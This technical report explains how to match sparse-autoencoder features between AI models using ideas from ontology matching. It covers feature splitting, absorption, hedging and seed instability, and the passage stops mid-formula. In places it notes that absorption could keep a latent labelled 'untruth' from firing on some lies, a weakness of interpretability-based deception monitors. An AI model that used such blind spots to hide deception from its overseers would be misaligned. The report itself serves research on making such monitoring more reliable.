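# Matching Features Between AI Models When One Splits a Concept That Another Lumps Together

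## Features, ontologies and what it means to match them

Matching features between AI models means working out which features of one neural network correspond to which features of another. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside these networks, put a lot of effort into finding and labelling a model's features. When a new model comes out, they would like to carry over the labels, and the monitoring and control tools that depend on them, instead of starting again. That works smoothly only if the two models divide the world into the same concepts, and often they don't. One model may have a single feature where another has several, or a feature may have no counterpart.

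People who maintain databases and scientific vocabularies have long had a similar problem. Two disease vocabularies, or two editions of an animal classification, rarely use exactly the same categories. Ontology matching, the field that deals with this problem, has a notation for the ways two concepts can relate and methods for catching matches that contradict one another. How much of this applies to neural networks depends on how much a feature resembles a concept in an ontology.

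### Activations, features and latents

A neural network processes an input, such as a passage of text, in a series of layers. At any chosen point in the series, its state on input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers called the activations, written $a(x)\in\mathbb{R}^n$. A feature is a property of the input or of the model's processing that the model represents in its activations, such as the text being in French or a sentence being a question. A single entry of $a(x)$ seldom corresponds to a single feature. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than there are entries in $a(x)$, so each entry helps represent many features.

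A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to undo this packing. It rewrites the activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. In the form that Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, review, with the letters slightly changed, the encoding step is

$$h(x)=\sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a(x)-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

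and the reconstruction step is

$$\hat a(x)=b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_{j=1}^{m}h_j(x)\,d_j .$$

Training sets the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$, the offsets $b$ and the directions $d_j$. The function $\sigma$ turns most of the $m$ scores into zeros. In a ReLU SAE, $\sigma$ replaces negative scores with zero, and training minimises $\|a-\hat a\|^2+\lambda\sum_j h_j$, where a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer items active but makes the reconstruction worse. A Top-K SAE keeps only the $k$ largest scores, so it needs no penalty term.

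Each pair of an activation value $h_j$ and a direction $d_j$ is a latent, and the set of latents is the dictionary. Dictionaries are big. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (Yang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses one for Google's Gemma-2-9B model that has 131,072 latents, of which about 114 are active at a time. The website Neuronpedia publishes machine-written labels for nearly all the latents in this dictionary.

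*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) uses "latent" for the learned component and "feature" for the property that such components may capture. One latent may capture exactly one feature, part of one, or a mix of several. Researchers compare latents because those are what they can compute, and they hope to learn about features from the comparison.

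Two other tools work on activations directly. A probe is a simple classifier that detects whether a concept is present, usually by comparing $w\cdot a(x)$ with a threshold, where $w$ is a direction in activation space. A steering direction is a vector $v$ that researchers add to the activations, replacing $a(x)$ with $a(x)+\alpha v$, to push the model's behaviour towards a concept. Studies often combine the tools. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), for instance, used probes to find where in a model certain preferences showed up most strongly and then an SAE to decompose those activations. Probes and steering directions are both specific to one model's activation space, so interpreting them in another model requires first working out how the two spaces correspond.

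### One feature in model A, three in model B

Suppose model A has a single feature, D, for untrue statements made to someone. Model B instead has three narrower features: L for lies told for advantage, R for falsehoods in fiction or role play, and P for polite untruths, such as praise for an unwanted present. We can describe the same relation as B splitting D or as A merging L, R and P.

Suppose a team has a well-tested probe for D and wants the equivalent for model B. L looks closest to what the team cares about, but D also covered polite untruths. Using L, R and P together would flag novelists for writing fiction. The labels also don't determine which cases each feature covers. An honest mistake is an untrue statement made to someone, so D may be active on it while L, R and P are all inactive. A false sentence in a novel's narration isn't obviously made to anyone, so R may be active on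 it when D is not.

### Concepts, axioms and correspondences

In computer science, an ontology is a machine-readable vocabulary together with logical statements about its terms. *Uncertainty in Automated Ontology Matching* (Osman, Pileggi and Ben Yahia, 2023) defines one as a collection of concepts, individuals, properties, data values and axioms. For example, Rome is an individual, City is a concept, and "capital of" is a property that links Rome to Italy. Two kinds of axiom matter most for matching. Subsumption, written ⊑, means that every case of the first concept is a case of the second, as in Sparrow ⊑ Bird. Disjointness means that two concepts share no cases, as with Bird and Mammal. From these two axioms, a program can infer the unstated fact that no sparrow is a mammal.

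A correspondence links an entity in one ontology to an entity in another. Osman and colleagues write it as $\langle e_1,e_2,r,\theta\rangle$, where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the entities, $r$ is the relation between them, and $\theta$ is a confidence between 0 and 1. Taboada, Martinez and colleagues (2025), in *Ontology Matching with Large Language Models and Prioritized Depth-First Search*, give a real example in which "clear cell sarcoma of soft tissue" in a cancer vocabulary is equivalent to "clear cell sarcoma" in a disease ontology. A set of correspondences between two systems is called an alignment, which is unrelated to aligning AI with human values. Alignments are normally partial, meaning some entities have no partner, and many-to-many, meaning others have several.

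For Osman and colleagues, the confidence value expresses how strongly the matching program supports the relation. A confidence of 0.6 in "D is the same as L" therefore doesn't mean that D and L share 60% of their cases. *Ontology alignments*, an overview by Exmo, the research group at Inria in Grenoble that helped to formalise the subject, also gives an interpretation closer to shared cases. Two ontologies classify the same items, and the weight measures how precisely and completely the items can be re-sorted from one set of classes into the other. This interpretation suits features better, since researchers can run two models on the same texts and count the cases their features share.

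### The five possible relations

To apply this to features, we have to treat a feature as a set of cases. Zhang and colleagues treat latent $j$ as the set of inputs on which it is active, $\{x: h_j(x)>0\}$. People who label latents by looking at the examples that activate them most strongly already do something similar.

Any two such non-empty sets, $X$ and $Y$, are related in exactly one of five ways. They may share no cases. If they do share cases, each may or may not also have cases of its own, which gives the other four possibilities.

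| Relation of X to Y | Shared cases | Cases only in X | Cases only in Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | yes | no | no |
| Narrower | yes | no | yes |
| Broader | yes | yes | no |
| Partly overlapping | yes | yes | yes |
| Disjoint | no | yes | yes |

Subsumption, $X\sqsubseteq Y$, means that X is either the same as Y or narrower than Y. Judging by their labels, L and P are narrower than D, while R is either narrower than D or partly overlaps it. L and P seem to overlap in cases such as flattery in a job interview, though they look disjoint at first.

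Biologists use the same five relations to compare classifications. *Reasoning over Taxonomic Change* (2014) aligns successive treatments of a beetle genus and lets an expert who is unsure enter a disjunction such as "same or broader". By default, it also requires every concept to have at least one member. This requirement matters for latents because a latent that never fires on the test inputs is an empty set, which is trivially contained in every set and disjoint from every set.

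Once a relation has a name, we can calculate with it. Euzenat (2008) proposed doing this with alignment relations in *Algebras of ontology alignment relations*, and Inants and Euzenat give an example with three ontologies. "Serial writer" in the first falls under "successful creator" in the second and is equivalent to "popular writer" in the third. We can therefore infer that "popular writer" falls under "successful creator" without consulting the ontologies again.

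Feature matching often doesn't identify how the matched features are related. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) pairs latents from two language models by how strongly their activations correlate, either one-to-one or with several latents allowed to share a partner. Correlation is symmetric, so a moderate value between D and L could mean that L is narrower than D or that the two partly overlap, and a probe would need different handling in each case. Letting latents share a partner shows that several of them resemble D, but not whether they cover all of D together.

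There is some reason to think that matching features between models is worthwhile. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) found that sparse features from two models typically agree better than the raw activations they come from, especially when one model handles images and the other text. Agreement here means that the two models give the same inputs the same nearest neighbours. This is evidence of shared structure overall, but it doesn't show whether any particular pair of features matches.

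### Three sources of an apparent mismatch

If a researcher finds D in model A's dictionary and L, R and P in model B's, the models themselves may differ. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) found a group of latents for CLIP, a model trained on images with their captions, that put swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards under one concept, "pool". They trace the merge to the captions, since these things look nothing alike and share only an English word. Their explanation is hard to doubt, though this is a single illustrative case.

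The dictionaries may also differ while the model stays the same. Suvorikova and colleagues trained several SAEs on one small language model, changing only the random starting point. Two latents from different runs were both most active on "mom", "dad" and "my". On texts about families, 98.75% of one latent's weight (its share of the total squared activation) went to the other, but that amount made up only 54.76% of the other's weight. If the two dictionaries had come from two models, this would have looked like a narrower concept in one of them. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) studies the same dependence on the starting point. This dependence is well enough known that researchers use the quality of such matches to measure an SAE's stability. Grandien and colleagues also ran several SAE methods on three image encoders, and the difficulties in getting a sensible hierarchy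 of latents depended much more on the SAE method than on the encoder.

The remaining possible cause is the test inputs. If the test texts contain no fiction and no small talk, R and P never fire, and D and L can look identical. Suvorikova and colleagues measured an effect of this kind by holding the SAEs fixed and comparing texts about animals with texts about families. In 91 of 120 tests, the share of one latent's weight going to a given counterpart differed between the two sets of texts. The average discrepancy between whole dictionaries changed much less, by about 2.6%, and in three larger models with ten runs each, they could not distinguish the change from zero. But opposite changes can cancel in an average, so a stable average is only weak evidence that any one latent's matches are stable.

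Even "the same inputs" is approximate when comparing two language models. *SharedSAE* (2026) trains one dictionary for several models, each with its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into pieces. The pieces differ between models, so there is no ready-made list of positions at which to compare activations.

Researchers can tell these sources apart by varying one at a time. They can first train several SAEs on model B. If some have one latent for untruths where others have three, the split comes from the dictionary. They can then repeat the comparison on a different collection of texts. A split that persists across both SAEs and texts is evidence that the models themselves differ.

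### Where the comparison with ontologies is weak

An ontology has axioms that someone wrote down, but a neural network doesn't, so no axiom makes L and R disjoint in model B. A researcher can observe only that the two were never active together on a finite set of texts, and they may be active together on another text.

Grandien and colleagues tried to recover at least a hierarchy. They borrowed requirements from older work on semantic networks, for example that "tennis" should be active whenever "tennis racket" is. Most SAE methods produce no explicit hierarchy, so the researchers built one afterwards from how often one latent is active given another. For a standard Top-K dictionary, the resulting graph included roughly a third of the latents, and the strengths of general and specific latents were largely inconsistent. They attribute this to absorption, in which a general latent is inactive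 on cases that a more specific one covers, so the latents for two nested concepts may not be nested themselves.

Conversely, when Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data whose labels had no parent-child relations, a hierarchy still appeared. The regions for inner clusters covered 92–95% of their outward neighbours, compared with 70–73% in the other direction. The researchers attributed this to the encoder's geometry.

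They also tested nesting on a real language model, Gemma-2-2B, using labels that are nested by definition, since every word beginning with "st" also begins with "s". For each label they took the smallest latent that fired on at least 70% of its cases. Of 58,104 nested pairs, 0.8% stayed properly nested. In 39% of pairs both labels landed on the same latent, and in 29% the labels neither nested nor merged. This is a spelling task, so it may exaggerate the problem for meanings. But weekdays showed a similar problem, with 60% of them falling outside the latent for "time". The latents did have a hierarchy of their own. When the researchers paired a latent with its nearest broader one, and the broader one was fairly specific, 70% of the pairs were sensible, such as Reuters and CNN under news media.

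Membership is also harder to define for features than for classes in an ontology, where a sparrow is a bird regardless of what is around it. In a Top-K SAE, a latent with a positive score is still set to zero if enough other latents score higher on the same input, so whether an input belongs to a latent's set depends on what else the input contains. Activations also vary in degree, so turning them into sets requires a threshold. Hirth and Hanika (2022) converted neuron activations into yes/no attributes this way in *Conceptual Views of Neural Networks* and found that choosing the threshold was difficult and depended on the task.

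Finally, feature labels are guesses. The latent that Zhang and colleagues found for words beginning with "b" also fires on "getBean" and "listBox", so "a b somewhere near the start" describes it better. Ontologies have a similar problem. *Two Influential Primate Classifications Logically Aligned* (Franz, Pier and colleagues, 2016) describes how names and meanings stop matching between editions of a standard reference on mammals. But taxonomists can consult written definitions. For features, both the labels and the axioms are estimates, and a logical method that takes them as given will carry their errors into its conclusions.

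### Has anyone repaired an alignment between features?

After collecting correspondences, ontology matchers check whether the correspondences together force any concept to be empty. If so, they remove or weaken correspondences until none is. This is called alignment repair, and it is an active field. *Consistency Is Not Coherence* (2026), for example, applies it to hand-written defence ontologies. Applying it to features of AI models is still a proposal, and there appears to be no published work that does so as of December 2026.

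Several lines of work come close to this. One labels neurons using description logic, the formal language behind most ontologies. In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024), a program takes images that activate a neuron, images that don't, and a background ontology, and returns a logical expression that separates the two sets of images, such as "footboard and chain" for one neuron. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) extends the method to three depths of a network. Neither paper matches one model's features to another's. Hirth and Hanika compare 24 models, but they measure the distance between whole networks and don't produce a list of correspondences that could be checked for contradictions.

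Yang and colleagues use the vocabulary closest to this report's, but they work in the opposite direction, using the latents of a single language model to match terms across ontologies, program code and formal mathematics. Their tests assume that every term has a counterpart. They leave to future work the problem of deciding whether a term has "none, one or several" under the constraints of the systems being merged, and that decision is the whole difficulty for D, L, R and P.

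## Why one dictionary splits a concept and another lumps it

When one dictionary splits a concept that another lumps together, the cause may be how researchers trained the SAEs rather than a difference between the models. Several parts of the training can produce this result, and they lead to different kinds of error.

### Larger dictionaries subdivide

An SAE with more latents has room for narrower ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites an early example in which a small dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three, one each for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. Researchers call this feature splitting.

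Leask and colleagues tested whether larger dictionaries only split the concepts in smaller ones or also add information the smaller ones lack. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and moved latents from one dictionary to another, which they call stitching. If adding a latent from the larger dictionary improves the smaller one's reconstruction, the latent carries new information. If the reconstruction gets worse, the combined dictionary represents the same information twice, and the new latent should replace an old one.

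There are too many combinations of latents to test them all, so the larger dictionary's latents were sorted by their cosine similarity to the closest latent in the smaller one. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Latents whose best match was below 0.7 tended to carry new information. One in the 1,536-latent dictionary was active on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the 768-latent dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding all the latents below the threshold to the smaller dictionary cut its squared error by almost 10%. So when a latent has no close match in a smaller dictionary, the concept may be missing there rather than covered by a broader latent.

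Some of the other latents resembled several latents of the smaller dictionary at once, so they weren't simple subdivisions. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of coloured shapes. Six latents, one for each of three colours and three shapes, can describe all nine combinations, but two have to be active each time. Nine latents, one for each combination, need only one active at a time, so sparsity favours them when the dictionary has room. The resulting "blue square" latent is narrower than both "blue" and "square", so the relations between a small and a large dictionary needn't form a tree.

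To see how common such combinations are, they trained another SAE on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary instead of on a model's activations. The new SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four per direction. The direction for "Einstein" broke down into parts for science, famous people and Germany, among others. GPT-4o-mini, given only descriptions of the parts, picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. But they accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so a lot of what the large dictionary contains isn't a recombination of those parts.

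### The sparsity penalty and absorption

Subdivision would be fairly harmless if the broad latent stayed active on all its cases. But *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) showed that the sparsity penalty favors turning it off on some of them whenever one feature implies another.

Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be orthogonal unit vectors representing the features "starts with S" and "is the word *short*". The activation is $f_1+f_2$ on "short" and $f_1$ on other words that start with S. An SAE with one latent for each feature reconstructs both activations perfectly, but on "short" both latents are active at 1, so the sparsity penalty is 2. If the "short" latent instead adds $f_1+f_2$ and the "starts with S" latent turns off whenever $f_2$ is present, the reconstruction is still perfect, but the penalty on "short" falls to 1.

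Chanin and colleagues prove this for every degree of absorption $\delta$ between 0 and 1. Latent 1 responds to $f_1-\delta f_2$ and adds $f_1$. Latent 2 responds to $f_2$ and adds $f_2+\delta f_1$. On "short" the activations are $h_1=1-\delta$ and $h_2=1$, and the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)f_1+(f_2+\delta f_1)=f_1+f_2,$$

whatever the value of $\delta$. If $p_{12}$ is the probability that both features occur and $p_1$ the probability that only $f_1$ does, the average penalty is

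$$p_{12}(2-\delta)+p_1 .$$

The average penalty falls steadily as $\delta$ rises, so training pushes towards full absorption. In the paper's simulation, the broad feature occurred 25% of the time and the narrow one 5%, which gives $p_{12}=0.05$ and $p_1=0.20$. Full absorption lowers the average penalty from 0.30 to 0.25.

In the proof, latent 2's direction gets longer as $\delta$ grows, but SAE training usually fixes the length at 1. With the length fixed, latent 2's activation on "short" has to be $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ instead. The penalty on "short" is then $1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which falls from 2 to about 1.41 as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1. The conclusion therefore still holds, though the saving is smaller than in the proof.

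Chanin and colleagues asked Gemma-2-2B for the first letter of various words, trained a linear probe for each letter, and looked for the SAE latent that best matched each probe. In one SAE, the latent for S looked like a good detector of words starting with S, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses, with 1 as the best) of 0.81. But it was inactive on "short", where a latent for the word itself was active instead. The "short" latent's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the S probe as the main latent's, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S". Turning off the "short" latent damaged the model's ability to name the letter. Turning it off after removing the S component from its direction had no significant effect.

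They contrast this with a harmless split in another SAE, which had one latent for words starting with capital L and another for words starting with lower-case l. Combining the two recovers "starts with L". After absorption, the missing cases are scattered over latents whose labels don't mention first letters, so nobody would think to include those latents.

To measure how often this happens, the researchers collected words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the letter's main latents. They counted a case as absorption if turning off one other latent had by far the largest effect and that latent pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. The true rate is probably higher, because the measure leaves out cases where several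 latents share the absorbed feature or the main latent is only weakened. In simulations, weakening occurred even when the narrow feature appeared without the broad one 5% of the time.

Absorption could stop a latent labelled "untruth" from firing on lies that are common enough to have their own latent, which would be a serious problem for monitoring.

### Narrow dictionaries and hedging

Making the dictionary smaller reduces absorption but causes a different error, called hedging. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studies SAEs with fewer latents than there are features. Ideally, each latent would represent one feature and ignore the features that have no latent. But if a missing feature is correlated with the one a latent represents, training mixes some of the missing feature into that latent.

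Squared reconstruction error is the cause, and the same two features show why. Suppose there is only one latent, with direction $d=f_1\cos\theta+f_2\sin\theta$. With the best possible activation value, the squared error on an input is $\|a\|^2-(d\cdot a)^2$. The best direction is therefore the one that maximises the average of $(d\cdot a)^2$, which is

$$p_1\cos^2\theta+p_{12}(\cos\theta+\sin\theta)^2 .$$

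At $\theta=0$, where the latent represents $f_1$ alone, the slope of this expression is $2p_{12}$, so tilting the latent towards $f_2$ helps if $f_2$ ever occurs. With the frequencies above, the best tilt has $\tan\theta\approx0.24$, so the latent contains about a quarter as much of $f_2$ as of $f_1$. The proportion was also about a quarter in the simulated SAE that Chanin and colleagues trained at the same frequencies.

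A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help here, because $f_2$ occurs only where the latent is already active. If the two features are negatively correlated, the latent includes a negative amount of $f_2$ instead.

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so the researchers measured hedging indirectly. They took SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, added 64 latents to each, and continued training both the enlarged SAE and a copy without the additions. If the old latents had been hedging, they should lose the parts that the new latents now represent. The researchers therefore measured how far the old latents' directions moved along the new ones, minus how far they moved along random directions. Across dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 latents, hedging was much worse at 4,096 and below, and it never reached zero. One new latent represented CSS style files in web pages. The old latent that lost the most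 to it represented "rel", an HTML attribute that pages use to link to such files.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity penalty | Squared reconstruction error |
| Worse when the dictionary is | Wider | Narrower |
| Which features it affects | Nested | Correlated, including nested |
| Effect on the broad latent | Inactive on some of its cases | Contains part of another feature |

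A comparison between a narrow dictionary and a wide one can therefore suffer from errors in both. The narrow dictionary's latent for lies may contain a little of "polite untruth", while the wide dictionary's may fail to fire on some lies. The two latents would then seem to overlap only partly, even if both came from a model with a single clean feature for lies.

### Features with more than one dimension

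The features discussed so far are single directions, but some features need more than one dimension. In the language model Mistral-7B, the activations for the twelve months form a ring in calendar order, which takes at least two dimensions. Moving an activation around the ring changes which month the model predicts. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) identified 77 latents in a published SAE that respond to month names. The 12 that contributed most to the representation of months supplied only 28% of the total activation of the 77.

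They also worked out how many latents such a feature requires. Suppose the feature has $d$ dimensions, its activations have length $t$, and the SAE can use at most $k$ latents for it at once, with $k$ smaller than $d$. To keep the error below $\varepsilon$, the number of directions $N$ must satisfy

$$N\ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k},$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. For a ring described by one latent at a time, halving the permitted error doubles this minimum. With three dimensions it quadruples.

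If the SAE can use $d$ latents at once, $d$ directions are enough, but the usual sparsity penalty is still lower with more. For a point at distance $t$ from the origin, halfway between two perpendicular directions, the penalty is $\sqrt2\,t$ if the SAE uses both directions, but only $t$ if it has an extra direction pointing straight at the point. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding such directions lowers the training loss, assuming the best possible activation values. The proof doesn't cover Top-K SAEs, which have no such penalty, but an experiment on simulated data suggests that they fragment features too. Cutting the number of active latents from 64 to 32 raised the number of latents sharing a 16-dimensional feature from about 32 to about 647, while the number sharing a 4-dimensional feature stayed near 8.

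The fragments may have no natural labels. Two dictionaries could cut the ring of months in different places, and a researcher comparing them would find many partial overlaps and few clean splits.

### Random starting points

Even SAEs with the same size, data and penalty learn partly different latents if they start from different random seeds. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the small language model Pythia-160M. They found the one-to-one pairing of latents with the greatest total similarity, once using the encoder directions, which determine when a latent is active, and once using the decoder directions, which active latents add to the reconstruction. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure,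 42% of latents were shared, and for SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

Adding more seeds reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's latents still appeared in none of the other eight dictionaries. Some of these latents had accurate labels, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so they weren't all noise.

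Leask and colleagues had found far better agreement, with 94% of latents having a close match in another dictionary of the same size. The kind of SAE probably explains much of the gap. They used ReLU SAEs, mostly with fewer latents. Paulo and Belrose themselves found more overlap for ReLU SAEs and for smaller dictionaries.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* gives the most detailed figures. For its main experiment, it trained 96 Top-K SAEs on GPT-2 and counted, for each latent in one SAE, how many of the other 95 had a latent with a similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of them. Most latents reappeared in either nearly all of the other SAEs or almost none. The share in each group depended on the type of SAE, as the table shows for dictionaries of 16,384 latents.

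| SAE type | Active latents | Variance explained | Latents in at least 95% of runs | Latents in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Hierarchical Top-K (one dictionary trained for several values of $k$) | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| Top-K | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

In this table, the more stable types reconstruct the activations less well. Longer training reduced the share of unstable latents in Top-K SAEs, but that share levelled off at around 8%.

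The unstable latents matter less individually. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. They also represent details of spelling more often. The word "substring" appears in 39% of their machine-written descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents. As a group, though, they cover nearly the same region of activation space in every run.

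A simulation shows how this can happen. The researchers created 80 ordinary features and 20 that all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the ordinary features in almost every run. They also found the plane, but learned different directions within it from run to run, so a given latent there reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This is much like the ring of months, where the seed determines how the ring is divided. The researchers don't claim that this effect explains every unstable latent.

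The amount of training data has a similar effect. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. A variant of the Top-K SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference, but only 2.2% of its latents were shared with the reference by Paulo and Belrose's criterion. With 50 million tokens, the shared portion rose to 28.9%. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that two dictionaries divide concepts in the same way.

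When Ghosh and colleagues dropped the 0.7 threshold and required only that the encoder and decoder pairings agree, the figure at 5 million tokens was 67%. That criterion is too loose, because one of the pairs it accepts, from a ReLU SAE, matches a latent for medical words with one for mathematical expressions and code. In the other two pairs they print, the matched latents have the same index number in both dictionaries. This suggests that the runs shared a starting point, which would inflate the agreement.

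### What the remedies fix

Nested dictionaries, also called Matryoshka SAEs, target absorption. For example, training might require the first 128 latents to reconstruct the activations on their own, then the first 512, and so on. A broad latent in the first group can't leave out cases without making that group's reconstruction worse. However, a group of 128 latents is itself a narrow dictionary, so nesting reduces absorption but increases hedging, as Chanin and colleagues point out in their work on hedging.

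Absorption subtracts the narrow feature from the broad latent and hedging adds it, so giving the inner groups of a nested SAE less weight can make the two errors cancel. This worked almost perfectly in a simulation with one broad feature and three narrow ones. On Gemma-2-2B, giving each group about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one beat both standard nested SAEs and ordinary SAEs on several tests, including classifying texts with a single latent. Both errors remained, however, and the best weights probably differ from latent to latent.

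*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) builds the hierarchy into the SAE. Each top-level latent has its own small dictionary of 16 or 64 sublatents, which can be active only when their parent is. Absorption usually breaks this relation. One top-level latent for marriage has sublatents for divorce, engagement and the marriage itself. On Gemma-2-2B, this design reconstructed activations better than a Top-K SAE. It doesn't guarantee that a parent covers every case its label suggests, and sublatents under different parents can still overlap.

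To represent features with several dimensions, Dalili and Mahdavi use groups of directions instead of single directions. Their SAE for GPT-2 has 4,096 groups of six directions and activates 20 groups at a time. On the first-letter test, its full absorption rate was 8.7%, compared with 21.4% for the best ordinary SAE. They also tested ten families of concepts, such as weekdays and countries, where average absorption was 23.9% for whole groups and 46.4% for single latents. Some of the gain on families comes from using a bigger unit, but the grouped SAE also did better on the first-letter test, which scored individual coordinates for every SAE.

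Grouping made reconstruction slightly worse and machine-written labels less accurate. It can also merge concepts. One group responds to days, months, years and seasons, so an ordinary dictionary would appear to split "time" many ways by comparison.

The remaining remedies aim to make dictionaries more consistent between runs. *Unstable Features* describes pooling the latents of several SAEs, removing duplicates, keeping those most likely to reappear and training the result briefly. The new dictionary had many more stable latents and reconstructed activations about as well as before. Other teams have tied the directions to the training data, or ordered the latents so that the early ones do most of the reconstruction. Absorption can still occur in consistent dictionaries, because if absorbing "short" lowers the training loss, every run may do it.

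### Is there a correct level of detail?

Leask and colleagues argue that no dictionary size is correct. If they are right, researchers can't make a split between models much easier to interpret by training every model's dictionary at the correct size. They define canonical units as a unique and complete set of features that don't break down into smaller ones. Small dictionaries are incomplete, and large ones contain latents like "Einstein" that do break down. When they used single latents to classify texts from eight datasets, no size was best on all of them. They recommend choosing the size to suit the task. Paulo and Belrose reach a similar view from their work on seeds, noting that dictionaries seem to diverge as they grow.

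Other evidence suggests that language models may have true features. About half the latents of the Top-K SAEs in *Unstable Features* reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and such latents carry most of the information that matters for reconstruction and prediction. In SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share was far smaller, although many latents still got plausible machine-written labels. So the stable latents reflect something that the model learned. In simulations by Chanin and colleagues, an SAE perfectly recovered every feature when the features were independent. Perhaps SAEs fail to find true features in language models only because those features are nested or correlated.

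Neither argument settles the matter. The simulations have true features because the researchers put them there. The stability figures compare dictionaries of equal size, so they show only that a division is reproducible at that size. A stable latent could still split the same way in every larger dictionary. On the other side, a decomposition that leaves 45% of the variance unexplained does not prove that "Einstein" is nothing more than its parts. A better test would be to train many dictionaries at each of several sizes and check whether the same latents are stable at every size.

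On current evidence, the region of activation space a group of latents covers seems fairly well determined, but how that region is divided into latents often isn't. It seems safest to treat "D covers L, R and P" as a statement about two particular dictionaries, and to record those dictionaries' sizes and sparsity settings alongside it.

### Comparing a model with itself

Researchers can estimate how many splits to expect when the models don't differ at all, even without settling that debate. They can train two dictionaries on model B with the same settings but different seeds, run their matching method on the pair and count the splits. They should do the same for model A. Only the splits between A and B in excess of these two baselines need to be explained by differences between the models.

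One pair of dictionaries gives only one estimate of the split rate, so it's better to train several per model. Five per model would give 10 pairs within A, 10 within B and 25 across the two. Suppose 30% of A's latents split on average in the comparisons across models. Different seeds alone could explain that if 26% to 33% of latents split within each model, but not if only 10% to 14% do.

The baseline may well be high. By Paulo and Belrose's criterion, 58% of latents lacked a partner even when the model, data and settings were identical. If a comparison between two models also gave 58%, that would be no reason to think the models differ. The figure counts latents that are absent from the other dictionary as well as ones that split, so it can't serve as a baseline for splits. Researchers need to run their own matching method on the control pairs to get one.

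The seeds also need to differ. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same seed. Two dictionaries from that collection would probably agree more than dictionaries trained from different seeds.

This control measures only the effect of the seed. Dictionaries of the same size can still differ in how finely they split concepts. If model B represents more features than model A, 16,384 latents make a relatively narrow dictionary for B, and hedging will be worse there. Researchers can check for this by repeating the comparison with dictionaries half and twice as large. The control also doesn't reveal errors that every run shares. If "starts with S" is inactive on "short" in every run, the dictionaries agree even though they all miss the word. Detecting such an error requires labelled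 examples and a probe, as in the first-letter test.

For a single concept, the control can be more direct, because we can count the concept's latents in many dictionaries of each model. If 19 out of 20 dictionaries of model A have one latent for untruths and 18 out of 20 dictionaries of model B have three, and this holds at several dictionary sizes, the models themselves probably differ.

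## Measuring whether two features coincide, nest or partly overlap

To count the splits between two dictionaries, we need to measure how much of one feature lies inside another. Ontology matching has a measure for this that carries over to AI models with few changes. *A Formal Semantics for Weighted Ontology Mappings* (Atencia, Borgida and colleagues, 2012) gives exact formulas for weights that describe the overlap in cases between two concepts rather than a matching program's confidence.

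### Weights as shares of a common set

Suppose two ontologies classify the same finite set of items. Let $C$ be the items that fall under some concept in the first ontology, and $G$ the items that fall under some concept in the second. Atencia and colleagues define the weight of $C\sqsubseteq G$ as the share of C's items that also fall under G. The weight of the converse, $C\sqsupseteq G$, is the share of G's items that fall under C. They call these shares recall and precision, two terms from the evaluation of classifiers:

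$$\text{recall}=\frac{|C\cap G|}{|C|},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{|C\cap G|}{|G|}.$$

The weight of an equivalence is the F-measure, which is the harmonic mean of the two:

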